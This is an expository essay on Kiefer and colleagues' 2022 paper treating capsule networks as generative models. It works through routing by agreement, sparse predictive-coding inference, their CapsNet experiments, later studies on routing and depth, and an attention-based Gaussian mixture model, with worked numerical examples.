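# Alex B. Kiefer's work on capsule networks as generative models

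## Capsule networks, predictive coding and the question Kiefer's group asked

A capsule network is a neural network for recognising objects in images. Its units, called capsules, are small groups of neurons that each output a vector instead of a single number. The vector's length indicates whether a feature is present, and its direction encodes the feature's pose, which includes its position, orientation and similar properties relative to a standard view. An iterative procedure called routing by agreement then assigns parts in the image to wholes. In *Capsule Networks as Generative Models*, Kiefer, Millidge and colleagues (2022) argue that this procedure approximates Bayesian inference, in which a probability model of how scenes produce images is used to work backwards from an image to its causes. They test an alternative to routing based on this interpretation, and propose a probability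 model that borrows the attention operation of transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

Alex B. Kiefer, Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher L. Buckley wrote the paper. All four belonged to the AI company VERSES's research lab in Culver City, California. Kiefer also had a post at Monash University, Millidge at Oxford's MRC Brain Network Dynamics Unit and Buckley at the University of Sussex. They posted the paper on 6 September 2022, ahead of the Third International Workshop on Active Inference, which met in Grenoble on 19 September. The proceedings, *Active Inference* (2023), contain 25 of the 31 papers submitted. Buckley was one of the seven editors, though reviewing was double-blind.

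Kiefer came to the subject from philosophy, with a doctorate from the CUNY Graduate Center and a dissertation called "A Defense of Pure Connectionism", according to Kiefer's curriculum vitae (2019). Kiefer already had a research interest in neural networks then, and had written with the philosopher Jakob Hohwy on how the brain's models of the world could represent or misrepresent things. By 2023 VERSES listed Kiefer as a senior researcher.

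### Vision as graphics in reverse

A computer graphics program stores a scene as a tree. For a face, one node holds the face's pose, and the nodes below it hold the nose, eyes and mouth, each with a fixed transformation relative to the face. To draw the picture, the program combines the face's pose with each transformation to get the pose of every part, then fills in the pixels. Capsule networks try to recover the tree from the pixels, which is usually called inverse graphics.

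Capsule networks are appealing because the spatial relation between a part and its whole stays the same when the viewpoint changes. If a head turns, the pixels change in complicated ways and the pose of every part changes too, but the nose stays in the same place on the face. The same matrix therefore maps the nose's pose to the face's pose from any angle. Ordinary convolutional networks apply the same learned feature detectors at every position in the image, so they generalise in this way across shifts, but not across rotations or changes of scale.

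The network can also use the matrices to test whether a whole is present. The nose capsule predicts the face's pose through one matrix, and the mouth capsule predicts it through another. If the image shows a face, the predictions coincide, which rarely happens by chance in a space of many dimensions. Shuffling the features leaves all the parts present but makes their predictions differ. De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues (2022) call this the Picasso problem in *Learning with Capsules*, a survey of the field. They also note that nothing constrains the learned matrices to be geometric transformations, so the "poses" may not be poses in the literal sense.

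Some evidence suggests that it is more than that. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) changed the 16 components of a trained digit capsule one at a time and decoded the results into images. One component almost always controlled the digit's width, and others controlled local details such as the size of the loop in a 6. Sabour and colleagues also trained a capsule network on digits that varied only in position and natural handwriting, then tested it on digits with small rotations, stretches and skews. It classified 79 percent correctly, compared with 66 percent for a convolutional network that had done equally well on the unaltered digits.

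In a tree, each part has a single parent. Kiefer and colleagues give the example of an eye, which is unlikely to belong to two faces at once. The assignment of parts to wholes, or parse tree, differs between images, so the network has to work it out for each image and cannot store it in its weights. The single-parent constraint matters most when objects overlap. In an image of an 8 on top of a 1, the loop of the 8 is also decent evidence for a 0. Once the 8 has accounted for the loop, the loop should stop counting as evidence for the 0, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

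### How CapsNet routes parts to wholes

Sabour and colleagues tested these ideas with a small network called CapsNet. An ordinary convolutional layer turns the image into 256 maps of local features. A second layer, PrimaryCaps, groups these features into 1,152 capsules of 8 neurons each. The last layer, DigitCaps, has ten capsules of 16 neurons, one for each digit. Each connection between a primary capsule and a digit capsule has a separate matrix, and routing takes place only between these two layers.

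Write uᵢ for the output of lower capsule i and Tᵢⱼ for the matrix that links it to higher capsule j. The product Tᵢⱼuᵢ is capsule i's prediction for the pose of j. Capsule j adds up the predictions that reach it, each with a weight cᵢⱼ, and passes the sum through a function f:

vⱼ = f( Σᵢ cᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ uᵢ ),  where f(x) = ( ‖x‖² / (1 + ‖x‖²) ) · ( x / ‖x‖ )

This function, called the squash, changes a vector's length but not its direction. A length of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.01, a length of 1 becomes 0.5, and a length of 10 becomes 0.99. The output is always shorter than 1, so its length can represent a probability.

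That leaves the weights. Kiefer and colleagues write the routing update as a pair of equations, with k counting the rounds:

bᵢⱼ(k) = bᵢⱼ(k−1) + (Tᵢⱼ uᵢ) · vⱼ(k−1)

cᵢ(k) = softmax( bᵢ(k−1) )

bᵢⱼ is a running score for the link between capsules i and j, starting at zero. Each round adds the agreement, which is the dot product of what i predicted for j and what j output. The softmax exponentiates capsule i's scores and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and sum to one across the possible parents. Read literally, the first equation uses an output vⱼ(0) before any round has produced one, but this differs from the original procedure only in the indexing. In the original, each round computes the weights, then the outputs, and then adds the agreement with those outputs.

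Suppose a lower capsule has two possible parents. Both scores start at 0, so each parent has a weight of 0.5. The capsule's prediction has an agreement of 0.8 with the first parent and −0.2 with the second. The scores become 0.8 and −0.2, and the softmax gives the first parent a weight of e^0.8 / (e^0.8 + e^−0.2) = 2.23 / 3.04, or 0.73, leaving 0.27 for the second. If the agreements are the same in the next round, the scores reach 1.6 and −0.4 and the weights become 0.88 and 0.12. These weights are used in the third round, the last of the three that Sabour and colleagues recommend.

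The weights depend only on the difference between the scores. Agreements of 1.8 and 0.8 would have produced the same weights, so a link's weight can fall even while its score rises. In a real run, the agreements would change. As the first parent receives more of the capsule's prediction, its output turns towards that prediction, the agreement grows, and the weights separate faster.

Each part in CapsNet has ten possible parents, however, so its output concentrates on one of them considerably more slowly. If one parent has an agreement of 0.8 and the other nine have −0.2, the favoured parent's weight goes from 0.10 to 0.23 to 0.45, so over half of the part's output still goes to the other parents in the last round. Feedback would improve on this, but a softmax never drives a weight to exactly zero, so routing by agreement favours a single parent without enforcing one.

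To test how much routing helps, Sabour and colleagues trained CapsNet on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with either one or three rounds of routing. With one round the weights are still equal, so the network in effect does no routing. The loss function pushes the length of the correct digit's capsule above 0.9 and the others below 0.1, and adds a small penalty when a decoder cannot redraw the image from the correct capsule. Three rounds cut the error from 0.29 to 0.25 percent, a difference of four images in a test set of ten thousand. Without the redrawing penalty, the error went from 0.34 to 0.35 percent, well within the variation between runs. The gain was larger on pairs of overlaid digits whose bounding boxes overlapped by about 80 percent, where the error fell from 7.5 to 5.2 percent. One would expect a single-parent rule to help there, since the same strokes could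 be assigned to either digit.

### Generative models and prediction errors

A generative model is a probability model of how hidden causes produce observations. For images of digits, it would give the probability p(z) of each combination z of digit and pose, and the probability p(x|z) of each image x given that combination. Sampling z from p(z) and then x from p(x|z) produces a new image. Inverting the model means inferring the causes of a given image. Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of those causes, p(z|x) = p(x|z) p(z) / p(x). Computing p(x) requires a sum over every possible combination of causes, which is infeasible for any model of realistic size.

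Variational inference gets round this by choosing a simpler distribution q(z) and adjusting it until it fits the posterior as well as it can. The quantity to minimise is the variational free energy:

F = KL[ q(z) ‖ p(z|x) ] − log p(x)

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the posterior and is zero only when they match. The second term does not depend on q, so any change to q that lowers F must bring q closer to the posterior. F also equals the average, under q, of log q(z) − log p(x, z), which one can compute because it does not contain the posterior.

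The formula for free energy becomes much simpler in a network if we assume that the activities in each layer follow a Gaussian distribution around a prediction from the neighbouring layer, that all the variances are fixed at one, and that q is narrowly concentrated on one best guess. Free energy, F, is then half the sum of the squared prediction errors, up to a constant. For example, a layer might predict 0 for a single hidden activity μ in the layer below, which in turn predicts that a pixel has the value μ. If the pixel's actual value is 2, then F = ½μ² + ½(2 − μ)², which equals 2 at μ = 0. Small steps that reduce F raise μ until the two errors balance at μ = 1, halfway between the predicted 0 and the actual 2, where F is 1.

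A predictive coding network does this with many layers at once. Kinghorn, Millidge and Buckley (2023), in *Preventing Deterioration of Classification Accuracy in Predictive Coding Networks*, describe a typical one for MNIST, with the label at the top, the image at the bottom, and each layer predicting the one below. To classify an image, the network performs iterative inference, holding the bottom layer fixed and adjusting the activities above it over many steps while the weights stay constant. Learning then changes the weights to reduce the remaining errors. One can also reverse the network so that the image predicts the label. Classification then takes a single pass, but producing an image from a label becomes harder. Kinghorn and colleagues found that classification accuracy in predictive coding networks can peak and then decline with further training because the layers converge at different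 speeds, and that restraining the weights prevents this decline.

Active inference, the theory behind the Grenoble workshop, extends the same idea to agents, which perceive, learn and act by minimising free energy under a generative model. These agents choose between plans by comparing each plan's expected free energy, a score that combines preferred outcomes with information gain.

### Two gaps

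Sabour and colleagues use some of this vocabulary to describe CapsNet. They call the starting scores log prior probabilities and treat each agreement "as if it was a log likelihood". Adding a log likelihood to a log prior and normalising the result is Bayes' rule, so routing does resemble Bayesian updating. But the agreement is a dot product, and they never specify a distribution whose logarithm it is. Routing also adds the agreement from the same image again in every round, whereas Bayesian updating counts each piece of evidence once. Finally, CapsNet's matrices run from parts to wholes, while a model of how scenes produce images has to run from wholes to parts.

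The first gap that Kiefer and colleagues name is that capsule networks have no explicit probability model. That seems right for CapsNet, but it was already too strong as a description of the field in 2022, and their own paper cites the exceptions. In *Capsule Networks* (2020), Smith, Schut and colleagues had written down a generative model that keeps the assumptions about scenes separate from the method of inference. In *Inference for Generative Capsule Models* (2021), Nazabal, Tsagkas and Williams had derived a variational algorithm that infers each object's transformation and assigns the observed parts to objects, and tested it on geometric shapes and faces. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also describe several later routing schemes with a statistical basis, which treat each higher capsule as a Gaussian cluster and the predictions from below as its data points. Smith's group, though, worked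 from a later design than the 2017 CapsNet, one in which a separate variable indicates whether a feature is present. The 2017 network, with its dot products and squash function, still had no probability model of its own.

The second gap is that nobody had shown why routing by agreement should work, or how it relates to established methods in machine learning. The case for it rested on the intuition about coinciding predictions and on test results, which were slim for single digits. Kiefer and colleagues also cite two later studies in which the usual routing algorithms did badly. They suggest that routing matters because of the result it is meant to produce, a parse tree with few active capsules and one parent per part, and that other algorithms might produce that result equally well or better. One can test this in CapsNet by switching routing off, minimising prediction errors instead, and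 checking which capsules stay active.

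## Routing reinterpreted as sparse inference, and the experiments on it

### The argument from sparsity

Given an image, a capsule network has to infer the digit at the top and the activities of every capsule in between. These activities together make up the parse tree. Kiefer and colleagues' first premise is that the purpose of routing is to infer a posterior over parse trees given the image.

Their second premise is that good parse trees are sparse. Given the single-parent constraint, the posterior should put nearly all its weight on one parent for each part, with a little left for a few alternatives when the image is ambiguous. If both premises hold, any method that infers the activities under a constraint favouring sparse ones should be able to replace routing by agreement.

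They propose using the iterative inference of a predictive coding network, with an L1 penalty, a term proportional to the size of each activity, added to the squared prediction errors. In probabilistic terms, the penalty is a prior that peaks sharply at zero. Treating routing as inference already had some support, since Smith's group had found that extra inference steps at test time improved a capsule network's reconstructions of rotated digits.

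"Sparse" here covers two different properties, that few capsules are active and that each part has few parents. In a picture of two faces, both face capsules should be active, but each eye should belong to only one of them. An L1 penalty on activities reduces the number of active capsules, and it affects the assignment of parts only indirectly, by leaving fewer parents to choose from.

### A network with three hidden units

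An appendix to the paper illustrates the idea with a very small network. It has three inputs, three hidden units and one output. Each input predicts the activity of its own hidden unit with a weight of 1, and the output prediction is the sum of the hidden activities. One can think of the inputs as features, the hidden units as candidate objects and the output as a label. Kiefer and colleagues fix the inputs x and the target y, then adjust the hidden activities h to minimise

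F = ½ Σᵢ (hᵢ − xᵢ)² + ½ (y − Σᵢ hᵢ)²

At the minimum, each hidden activity equals its input plus the error at the output: hᵢ = xᵢ + (y − Σh). Suppose the inputs are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 and the target is 1. The inputs sum to 1.4, which is more than the target, so inference lowers every activity by 0.1 and settles at (0.8, 0.2, 0.1), with all three objects still active.

An L1 penalty with a weight of 0.8 subtracts another 0.8 from each activity and stops at zero. The first unit settles at 0.55, which leaves an output error of 0.45. The second unit would then be at 0.3 + 0.45 − 0.8 = −0.05, so it stays at zero, and so does the third. Replacing the L1 penalty with half the squared norm of the activities gives (0.51, 0.21, 0.16), which is more even than the solution with no penalty. Kiefer and colleagues found the same pattern, with one object under the L1 penalty, several under no penalty, and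 nearly equal activities under the squared penalty.

In the sparse solution, the activity of the one remaining active unit has also shrunk. The output is now 0.55 when it should be 1, and F has risen from 0.02 to 0.23. When only one unit in this network stays active, its activity can't exceed the difference between the two largest inputs, which is 0.6 here, because a penalty large enough to reduce the second unit to zero lowers the first by at least as much. If the two largest inputs were 0.55 and 0.50, the remaining unit's activity could be at most 0.05.

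The L1 penalty removes weak candidates, but it does not make equally good parents compete. When the inputs are exactly tied, no penalty weight leaves exactly one unit active. Three inputs of 0.5 lead to three activities of 0.175 under the same penalty, and a weight of 1.5 or more sets all three to zero. Starting the network from an asymmetric state would not help, because the function being minimized has only one minimum, and it is symmetric.

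A fixed cost for each active unit, which does not grow with the unit's activity, would have a different effect. Kiefer and colleagues point out that a later routing method from Hinton's group, based on the expectation-maximisation algorithm, includes a cost of this kind. With a fixed cost of 0.05, the best solution to the first example is (0.95, 0, 0), with hardly any shrinkage. With three inputs of 0.5 and a fixed cost of 0.2, the best solution keeps one unit, which can be any of the three, at 0.75.

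The example is also limited because each input connects to only one hidden unit, and so has only one possible parent. When the second unit becomes inactive, the second input does not move to the first unit, and no unit accounts for it any more. The example therefore shows how a penalty selects an object, but not the other half of routing, which is choosing a parent for each input.

### Switching routing off in CapsNet

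The larger experiments use CapsNet and the MNIST digits. CapsNet learns from a margin loss, which has a separate term for each digit k:

Lₖ = Tₖ max(0, m⁺ − ‖vₖ‖)² + λ (1 − Tₖ) max(0, ‖vₖ‖ − m⁻)²

Tₖ is 1 if digit k is in the image and 0 otherwise, ‖vₖ‖ is the length of its capsule, and the constants are m⁺ = 0.9, m⁻ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5. A correct capsule of length 0.7 adds 0.04 to the loss, and a wrong one of length 0.5 adds 0.08. On images of single digits, the loss is therefore zero only when the correct capsule is long and the other nine are short.

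Kiefer and colleagues trained one CapsNet with three rounds of routing and another with none, in which each digit capsule squashes the unweighted sum of the predictions it receives. Both produced sparse outputs, so sparse outputs are not evidence that routing works. They conclude that the transformation matrices can learn this sparsity from the margin loss alone, and suggest that the loss acts as a prior favouring a confident choice of digit. That reading depends on the labels, however, because the loss has a separate term for each digit and favours two long capsules when an image is labelled with two digits.

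After 13 epochs, or passes through the training images, the standard network with routing classified 99.23 percent of the test digits correctly, and the one without routing 99.34 percent. Two more networks, trained without the auxiliary task of redrawing the image, reached 99.32 percent with routing and 99.29 percent without it. The four networks made between 66 and 77 errors each, and chance alone would move each count by about eight. The networks without routing learned more slowly at first and finished with a slightly higher loss. Routing may have helped optimisation slightly, but there is no sign that it improved accuracy.

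Kiefer and colleagues compare this with a gain of roughly 0.14 percentage points that they attribute to routing in the original CapsNet results. That figure seems to be the gap between CapsNet and an ordinary convolutional network, which had an error of 0.39 percent. The gap between one round of routing and three was 0.04 points. The two sets of results are therefore closer than Kiefer and colleagues suggest.

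They then replaced routing with iterative inference. They took a CapsNet trained without routing, ran an image through it once, fixed the label at the top and adjusted the activities for 500 steps at a rate of 0.01. One version minimised only the squared prediction errors, and the other also minimised the sum of the digit capsules' lengths, an L1 penalty that shrinks each capsule as a whole. The outputs were sparse with the penalty, but without it the activity spread over more of the capsules, though the correct one was still the longest.

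The network had the correct label throughout, so the correct capsule would be expected to come out longest, and the result does not test classification. A fair test would have left the label free and compared the accuracy with that of routing. The starting point is also odd, because a single pass through a network trained without routing already gives sparse outputs. Inference without the penalty therefore seems to have removed this sparsity, and the penalty seems to have restored it.

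The last experiment is the most relevant to parse trees. Kiefer and colleagues inserted another capsule layer between PrimaryCaps and DigitCaps. The network performed about as well as before, but without the margin loss, which applies only to the top layer, the new layer's activities were not sparse. A parse tree needs sparse middle layers, so inference with an L1 penalty would have been natural to try here, but they do not report trying it.

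They call these "largely negative findings", but say in the same sentence that the experiments support their view of routing as a way to induce sparsity. In the conclusion they go further and refer to a demonstration through "large-scale simulation of capsule networks". I put more weight on "largely negative". The experiments show that CapsNet does not need routing to produce sparse outputs, and that an L1 penalty can produce them when the answer is known, but not that sparse inference recovers a parse tree.

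### Does sparsity do the work of routing?

Two earlier studies had already separated sparsity from routing. In *Sparse Unsupervised Capsules Generalize Better*, Rawlinson, Ahmed and Kowadlo (2018) trained a capsule network similar in size to CapsNet without labels, solely to reconstruct its input. Routing stopped being selective, so every capsule contributed a little to every image, and changing one component of a capsule no longer produced a coherent change in the digit.

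To repair this, they ranked the 16 capsules in the top layer by how much routing weight each received and scaled down all but the highest. About one capsule stayed fully active and two more stayed partly active. But the same few capsules then won every time, so they added what they call a lifetime sparsity constraint, which raised the rank of capsules that seldom won and lowered the rank of those that won too often. After both changes, the capsules specialised again.

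On AffNIST, a set of distorted digits on which the original CapsNet had scored 79 percent, their network reached 90 percent. But they had trained its final classifier on the network's responses to distorted digits, whereas CapsNet was never trained on distorted digits. With a classifier trained only on responses to ordinary digits, accuracy was 17 percent. The 90 percent is better compared with the 61 percent that their network scored without the sparsity rule, when its classifier was also trained on responses to distorted digits. Sparsity seems to have improved the representation, but the improvement required a more elaborate rule than an L1 penalty.

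In *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019) compared five routing algorithms with two alternatives, equal weights and random weights. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, CapsNet's routing scored 88.4 percent after three rounds and 86.5 percent after ten, while equal weights scored 90.9 percent. Only one of the five algorithms beat both alternatives, and only by a small fraction of a point. Networks trained with routing also worked about as well when the researchers switched to equal or random weights for the test.

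Ten rounds of routing left most link weights close to zero and a few close to one, so each capsule in effect had a single parent. The second premise requires this structure, but accuracy fell as the network approached it. A sparse assignment is of little use if it links capsules to the wrong parents, and Paik and colleagues argue that such extreme weights also prevent the network from representing uncertainty.

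A later proof explains why routing goes to this extreme. Ye, Li and Shen (2025), in *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules*, found a function of the assignment weights that every round of CapsNet's routing lowers:

Ψ(C) = − Σⱼ ψ(‖sⱼ‖),  where ψ(z) = z − arctan z

Here sⱼ is the weighted sum of predictions that reaches higher capsule j, before squashing. The function ψ connects to the algorithm through its derivative, z² / (1 + z²), which is the length that the squash function gives a vector of length z. Because Ψ is concave, it has a minimum at a corner of the space of weights, where each lower capsule has exactly one parent. In the L1 example, the function is convex and its single minimum can leave several units active.

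This counts against the first premise, at least as a description of CapsNet's algorithm. The posterior for an ambiguous image should stay divided however long inference runs. Routing instead turns small differences into near certainty if it runs long enough, an effect that stopping after three rounds hides, and Ψ contains no term that rewards keeping alternatives open. Routing looks more like a search for one good assignment than the computation of a posterior, though Kiefer and colleagues could reply that they are describing its purpose, not its behaviour.

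### Do capsule networks form parse trees?

All this assumes there is a parse tree to infer. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption on 121 architectures, 81 of them on AffNIST and 40 on CIFAR10. If the network builds a new tree for each image, a capsule should send its output to different parents for different images. They measured this with a score that is zero when a capsule's weights never change, and equals the number of available parents when the capsule picks one parent at a time and uses all of them equally often.

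Their main example has four capsule layers with 16 capsules each, followed by ten digit capsules. These are averages over ten trained networks:

| Layer | Living capsules | Active on an average image | Living parents above | Routing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 14.9 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 14.9 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 3.8 |

Mitterreiter and colleagues conclude that routing in the middle layers is almost static, but the low scores there partly reflect how few living parents remain. Relative to the number of living parents, layers 2 and 3 score 0.25 and 0.30, about the same as layer 1. No layer scores above 0.38, so the networks fall well short of building a new tree for each image at every level.

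The dead capsules are a more serious problem. By the fourth layer, 10 of the 16 capsules give almost no output for any image. This can make the layer look sparse, but sparsity is useful when different capsules respond to different images. In layer 3, an average image activates 5.6 of the 7 living capsules, so even these are not very selective. In the first layer, every capsule is active on every image, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each one detects a particular part.

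Capsules die because the update to a capsule's outgoing matrix is proportional to the capsule's activity, and the learning signal that reaches the capsule is proportional to the matrix. Once both are small, neither can recover. The digit capsules avoid this because the margin loss acts on them directly, and its gradient does not fade as a capsule gets shorter. This explanation is consistent with the lack of sparsity in Kiefer and colleagues' middle layer, which also had no direct supervision. It also suggests that an L1 penalty during training could worsen the problem without something like Rawlinson's rule for keeping every capsule in use.

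Mitterreiter and colleagues also say that equal weights give better accuracy than routing. Their AffNIST results support this in all 21 models listed, for example with 92 percent against 88. But their CIFAR10 results contradict it. Routing is more accurate in 19 of 21 models and ties in the other two, and several deeper networks fail badly with equal weights. The 21 models are the ones that did best with routing, which biases the comparison in its favor, but the result also conflicts with Paik's on the same images. Paik's group placed the capsules on top of a 34-layer convolutional network, which may have left less for routing to add.

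Other routing methods have not solved the problem of depth. In *Vanishing Activations*, Everett, Zhong and Leontidis (2023) tested three of them, including two with an explicit statistical basis, in networks with one to ten added capsule layers. As the networks got deeper, more capsules died and accuracy fell. In one ten-layer network, all the capsules were dead by the end of training. The method that held up best learns its routing weights directly instead of using agreement. In *Mitigating Vanishing Activations in Deep CapsNets Using Channel Pruning*, Sahu and Altahhan (2024) added capsule layers to a CapsNet until its accuracy on CIFAR10 fell to about 10 percent, the level of guessing. Removing redundant channels from the earlier layers kept more capsules alive but only partly solved the problem.

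Size is a separate obstacle. CapsNet's routing layer has 1.5 million parameters for MNIST, but would need about 44 billion for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The best capsule network that Mitterreiter and colleagues could find scored 60 percent on ImageNet, when the leading conventional models scored about 90. Hardware may account for some of the gap, since De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues describe a capsule model that needed about a quarter of the arithmetic of a convolutional network but ran much more slowly on standard software. In *Masked Capsule Autoencoders*, Everett, Zhong and Leontidis (2024) improved accuracy by 9 percent by first training a capsule network to fill in hidden parts of images, but on only ten classes of ImageNet-sized pictures.

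Recent work has changed little. In 2021 Hinton proposed GLOM, a design that would represent parse trees without routing. Modi and Rawat (2026), in *Modern GLOM*, write that a working implementation has been hard to achieve, and that stacking capsule-style layers appears to make the assignment of parts worse. They propose encoding the relation between part and whole as a fixed angle between two vectors, but leave the quantitative results to a later paper.

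*SynDaCaTE* (Levi and van der Wilk, 2025) is the most direct recent test. It uses generated images of lines, characters and words whose true parts are known, so finding the parts in an image can be tested separately from assembling them into wholes. CapsNet needed more training images than a small convolutional network when both started from pixels. When both started from the internal features of a network already trained to find parts, they did about equally well. CapsNet's main weakness was therefore in finding the parts, which happens before routing, and its routing gave it no clear advantage in assembling them.

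Levi and van der Wilk then tested how well several other models could infer up to three objects from their true parts, given in random order. A model using transformer attention, with at least two layers, had less than a tenth of the error of any alternative. The comparison did not include CapsNet, and the attention model has no single-parent constraint.

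## The probability model built from attention and Gaussian mixtures

Kiefer and colleagues base their proposed probability model on the attention that did so well in Levi and van der Wilk's test. Unlike an L1 penalty, attention can assign a parent to each part, provided it is applied in the right direction.

### Which way the softmax runs

Attention works with three sets of vectors, called queries, keys and values. For each query, it takes the dot product with every key, turns these scores into weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to average the values. In matrix form, with one vector in each row:

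Z = softmax(QKᵀ) V

Transformers also divide the scores by √d, where d is the number of components in each key. In a language model, each word has a query, a key and a value, so the output for one word blends information from the words most relevant to it.

Like attention, a higher capsule in CapsNet outputs a blend of vectors, with softmax weights based on dot products. If attention replaced routing, with the wholes as queries and the parts supplying the keys and values, the weights for a face capsule would sum to one across the nose, the eyes and the mouth. If the nose fitted best, it would take weight away from the other parts, and it could also dominate a second face. Kiefer and colleagues call this a "single-child constraint", and it is the opposite of what a parse tree needs. Standard transformers have the same constraint, as Ding, Fan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Attention that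 does not Explain Away*, because the weights for each unit in the upper layer sum to one over the units in the lower layer.

Kiefer and colleagues therefore run attention downwards. Write uᵢ for the vector of lower capsule i, and ûᵢⱼ for the pose that whole j predicts for it. The current uᵢ is the query, and the predictions are both the keys and the values:

aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ( uᵢ(k−1) · ûᵢⱼ )

uᵢ(k) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ûᵢⱼ

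The weights now sum to one across the wholes, so the wholes compete for each part. A face can still have many parts because each part has its own softmax.

The same update retrieves items from an associative memory, a network that completes a stored pattern from an approximate cue. Here the predictions are the stored patterns and the part's current state is the cue. Singh and Buckley derive this update for the modern Hopfield network in *Attention as Implicit Structural Inference* (2023) and note that it finds the closest pattern when the patterns are well separated.

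Kiefer and colleagues get the matrices for the downward predictions by transposing the array of upward ones. Transposing a matrix reverses a rotation but not a change of scale. A matrix that only doubles lengths is its own transpose, so a part sent up and back down would come out at four times its original length. A working version would probably have to learn the downward matrices separately.

### Does repeated attention pick one parent?

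Kiefer and colleagues claim that repeating the update "precisely enforces the single-parent constraint". They argue that the part moves towards the prediction it most resembles, which raises that prediction's weight and so moves the part further towards it. This feedback exists, but it is not always strong enough to make one prediction dominate.

Suppose two wholes predict (1, 0) and (0, 1) for a part that starts at (0.8, 0.6), and the scores are multiplied by a constant β before the softmax. With β = 1, the first whole's weight is 0.55 after one update and 0.525 after two, and it keeps falling towards 0.5, so repeated updates remove the first whole's small initial advantage. With β = 10, the weight is 0.88 after one update and 0.9995 after two.

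The dividing line in this example is β = 2. Just above it, the preference survives without becoming decisive, and at β = 3 the weight settles at 0.93. For any two predictions of equal length r, separated by an angle θ, the condition for selecting one is

β r² (1 − cos θ) > 2

The equation from Kiefer's group has no scale factor, so β is 1. If the predictions have a length of at most 1, as capsule outputs do, the left-hand side cannot exceed 2 and the weights always drift back to an even split. The matrices could learn to make longer predictions. With the usual transformer scaling and the eight neurons of a primary capsule, two predictions at right angles would need a length of about 2.4 to prevent this drift. *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) describes a similar limit for attention over clustered inputs, where attention selects one cluster only if that cluster's weight is close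 to 1 and otherwise blends the clusters.

Adding up the scores from round to round, as CapsNet does, makes the weight in the same example with β = 1 rise from 0.55 to 0.57 and 0.61, and pass 0.99 at the tenth update. Kiefer and colleagues mention this accumulation as an optional way to imitate routing more closely, and expect attention to produce a routing-like effect without it. For predictions of ordinary length, accumulation seems to be essential to that effect. However, it counts the same evidence again in every round, as routing does.

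### The mixture model

To turn attention into a probability model, Kiefer and colleagues use a mixture of Gaussians for each part:

p(uᵢ | ûᵢ) = Σⱼ πᵢⱼ N(uᵢ; ûᵢⱼ, σᵢⱼ)

To generate part i, the model picks whole j with probability πᵢⱼ, then draws the part's pose from a Gaussian centred on that whole's prediction, with standard deviation σᵢⱼ. Each part therefore has exactly one parent in any draw. The probability of a layer is the product of these mixtures over its parts, so the parts are independent given the wholes' predictions.

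Unlike the mixture, attention outputs an average. If the two wholes above are equally likely, the mixture generates parts near (1, 0) or (0, 1), while attention outputs (0.5, 0.5), which neither whole predicts.

The mixing weights πᵢⱼ come from von Mises–Fisher distributions, which are probability distributions over directions. For unit vectors x and m, the density is

VMF(x; m, κ) = C(κ) exp(κ m · x)

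Here m is the mean direction, κ determines how tightly the other directions cluster around it, and C(κ) makes the total probability one. At κ = 0, all directions are equally likely. Kiefer and colleagues chose this distribution because its exponent contains the dot product that attention uses, and because each pair of capsules can have its own κ. They compute the density of the part's direction around each prediction and pass these densities through a softmax:

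πᵢ = softmaxⱼ( VMF(uᵢ; ûᵢⱼ, κᵢⱼ) )

This is circular because the model must pick a whole before generating a part, but the probability of picking each whole depends on the part's pose. As a result, the total probability need not be one. For the earlier predictions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with κ = 1 and very narrow Gaussians, nearly all of the first Gaussian's probability lies close to (1, 0), where its weight is 0.55. The same holds for the second Gaussian at (0, 1), so the total is about 1.11. With κ = 10, the total is about 1.55.

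One could divide by the total, but this would complicate learning because the total changes with the predictions and the parameters. Computing the weights from the part's pose in the previous round would also make the probabilities sum to one, but the model would then describe the steps of an algorithm rather than how a scene produces its parts.

Another difficulty is that the softmax exponentiates its inputs, so it gives Bayesian probabilities only when those inputs are logarithms. Chedid (2026) explains this requirement in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, with an example of two sources that have equal prior probability and likelihoods of 0.4 and 0.2. Bayes' rule gives the first source a probability of 2/3. A softmax of the log-likelihoods gives the same answer, but a softmax of the raw likelihoods gives 0.55.

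Kiefer's equation uses raw densities rather than their logarithms, so its weights differ from attention's. For a part at (1, 0) with κ = 10, the densities give the first whole a weight of 0.78, while their logarithms would give 0.99995. The weights from densities also change with the number of dimensions. With κ = 1, they give 0.55 in two dimensions and 0.51 in eight, while the logarithms give 0.73 in any number of dimensions.

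A von Mises–Fisher distribution ignores the length of a capsule's vector, which indicates whether the capsule's feature is present. A whole that is almost certainly absent can therefore receive as much weight as one that is present if its prediction points in the right direction. A model could correct this by making κ depend on the length of the prediction.

These are all checks on the equations. Kiefer and colleagues report no experiments with the model and leave a variational method for inverting it to future work.

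### A simpler model that gives attention exactly

An ordinary Gaussian mixture avoids both the circular dependence and the problem with the logarithms. Suppose each of the wholes is equally likely to be the parent of part i, and the part's pose is Gaussian around the parent's prediction with the same variance s² for every whole. Given the part, Bayes' rule says that the probability of whole j is proportional to

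exp( −‖uᵢ − ûᵢⱼ‖² / 2s² )

The squared distance equals ‖uᵢ‖² + ‖ûᵢⱼ‖² − 2uᵢ · ûᵢⱼ. The first term is the same for every whole and cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one. If all the predictions have the same length, the second term cancels too, which leaves

P(j | uᵢ) = softmaxⱼ( uᵢ · ûᵢⱼ / s² )

These are the attention weights, with β = 1/s². Nguyen and colleagues had already published this derivation for transformers in *Improving Transformers with Probabilistic Attention Keys* (2021). Setting s² = √d gives the standard transformer scaling.

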